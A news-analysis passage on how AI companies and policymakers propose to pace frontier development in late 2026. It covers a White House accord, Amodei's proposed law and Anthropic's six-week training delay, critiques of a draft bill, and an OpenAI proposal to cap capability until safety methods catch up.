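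In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. A leader that calls for a general slowdown may be sincere, but it would also benefit if its competitors stopped trying to overtake it.

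On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to have internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is not legally enforceable. Auditors could help check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but the accord contains no such promise, so a company could sign it without giving up any of its lead. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments.

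On 30 November he proposed a law that would let the government block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless their safeguards had improved to match. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. If each generation took four months to develop and depended entirely on the one before, the wait would add 50 to 75% to development time. The actual delay would be shorter, because developers could continue with older models while they waited. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, which by the same calculation would add at most 12%. Alignment and security work would not have to wait.

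Earlier in the autumn, Anthropic had given congressional offices a less ambitious draft bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying it wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. Anthropic said it was still working out whether Amodei's ideas about pacing could become policy. Mowshowitz thought the draft was too weak to justify overriding state laws.

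Amodei announced the six-week training delay in the same November essay. It would use up half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, or an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China. It may also set back progress more than a similar delay would have before. The research organization METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of progress now would equal about 12 weeks of progress then. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time.

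Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The newsletter still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. Some of the rise came from index funds that had to buy the shares, but investors clearly did not regard six weeks as a serious loss. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety by January.

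Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and the limit would rise as safety methods improved. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that it had reliable protection against the new risks, starting with people's ability to monitor and understand what its models were doing. If enforced, this would stop a company from gaining an advantage by skipping the safety work. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.
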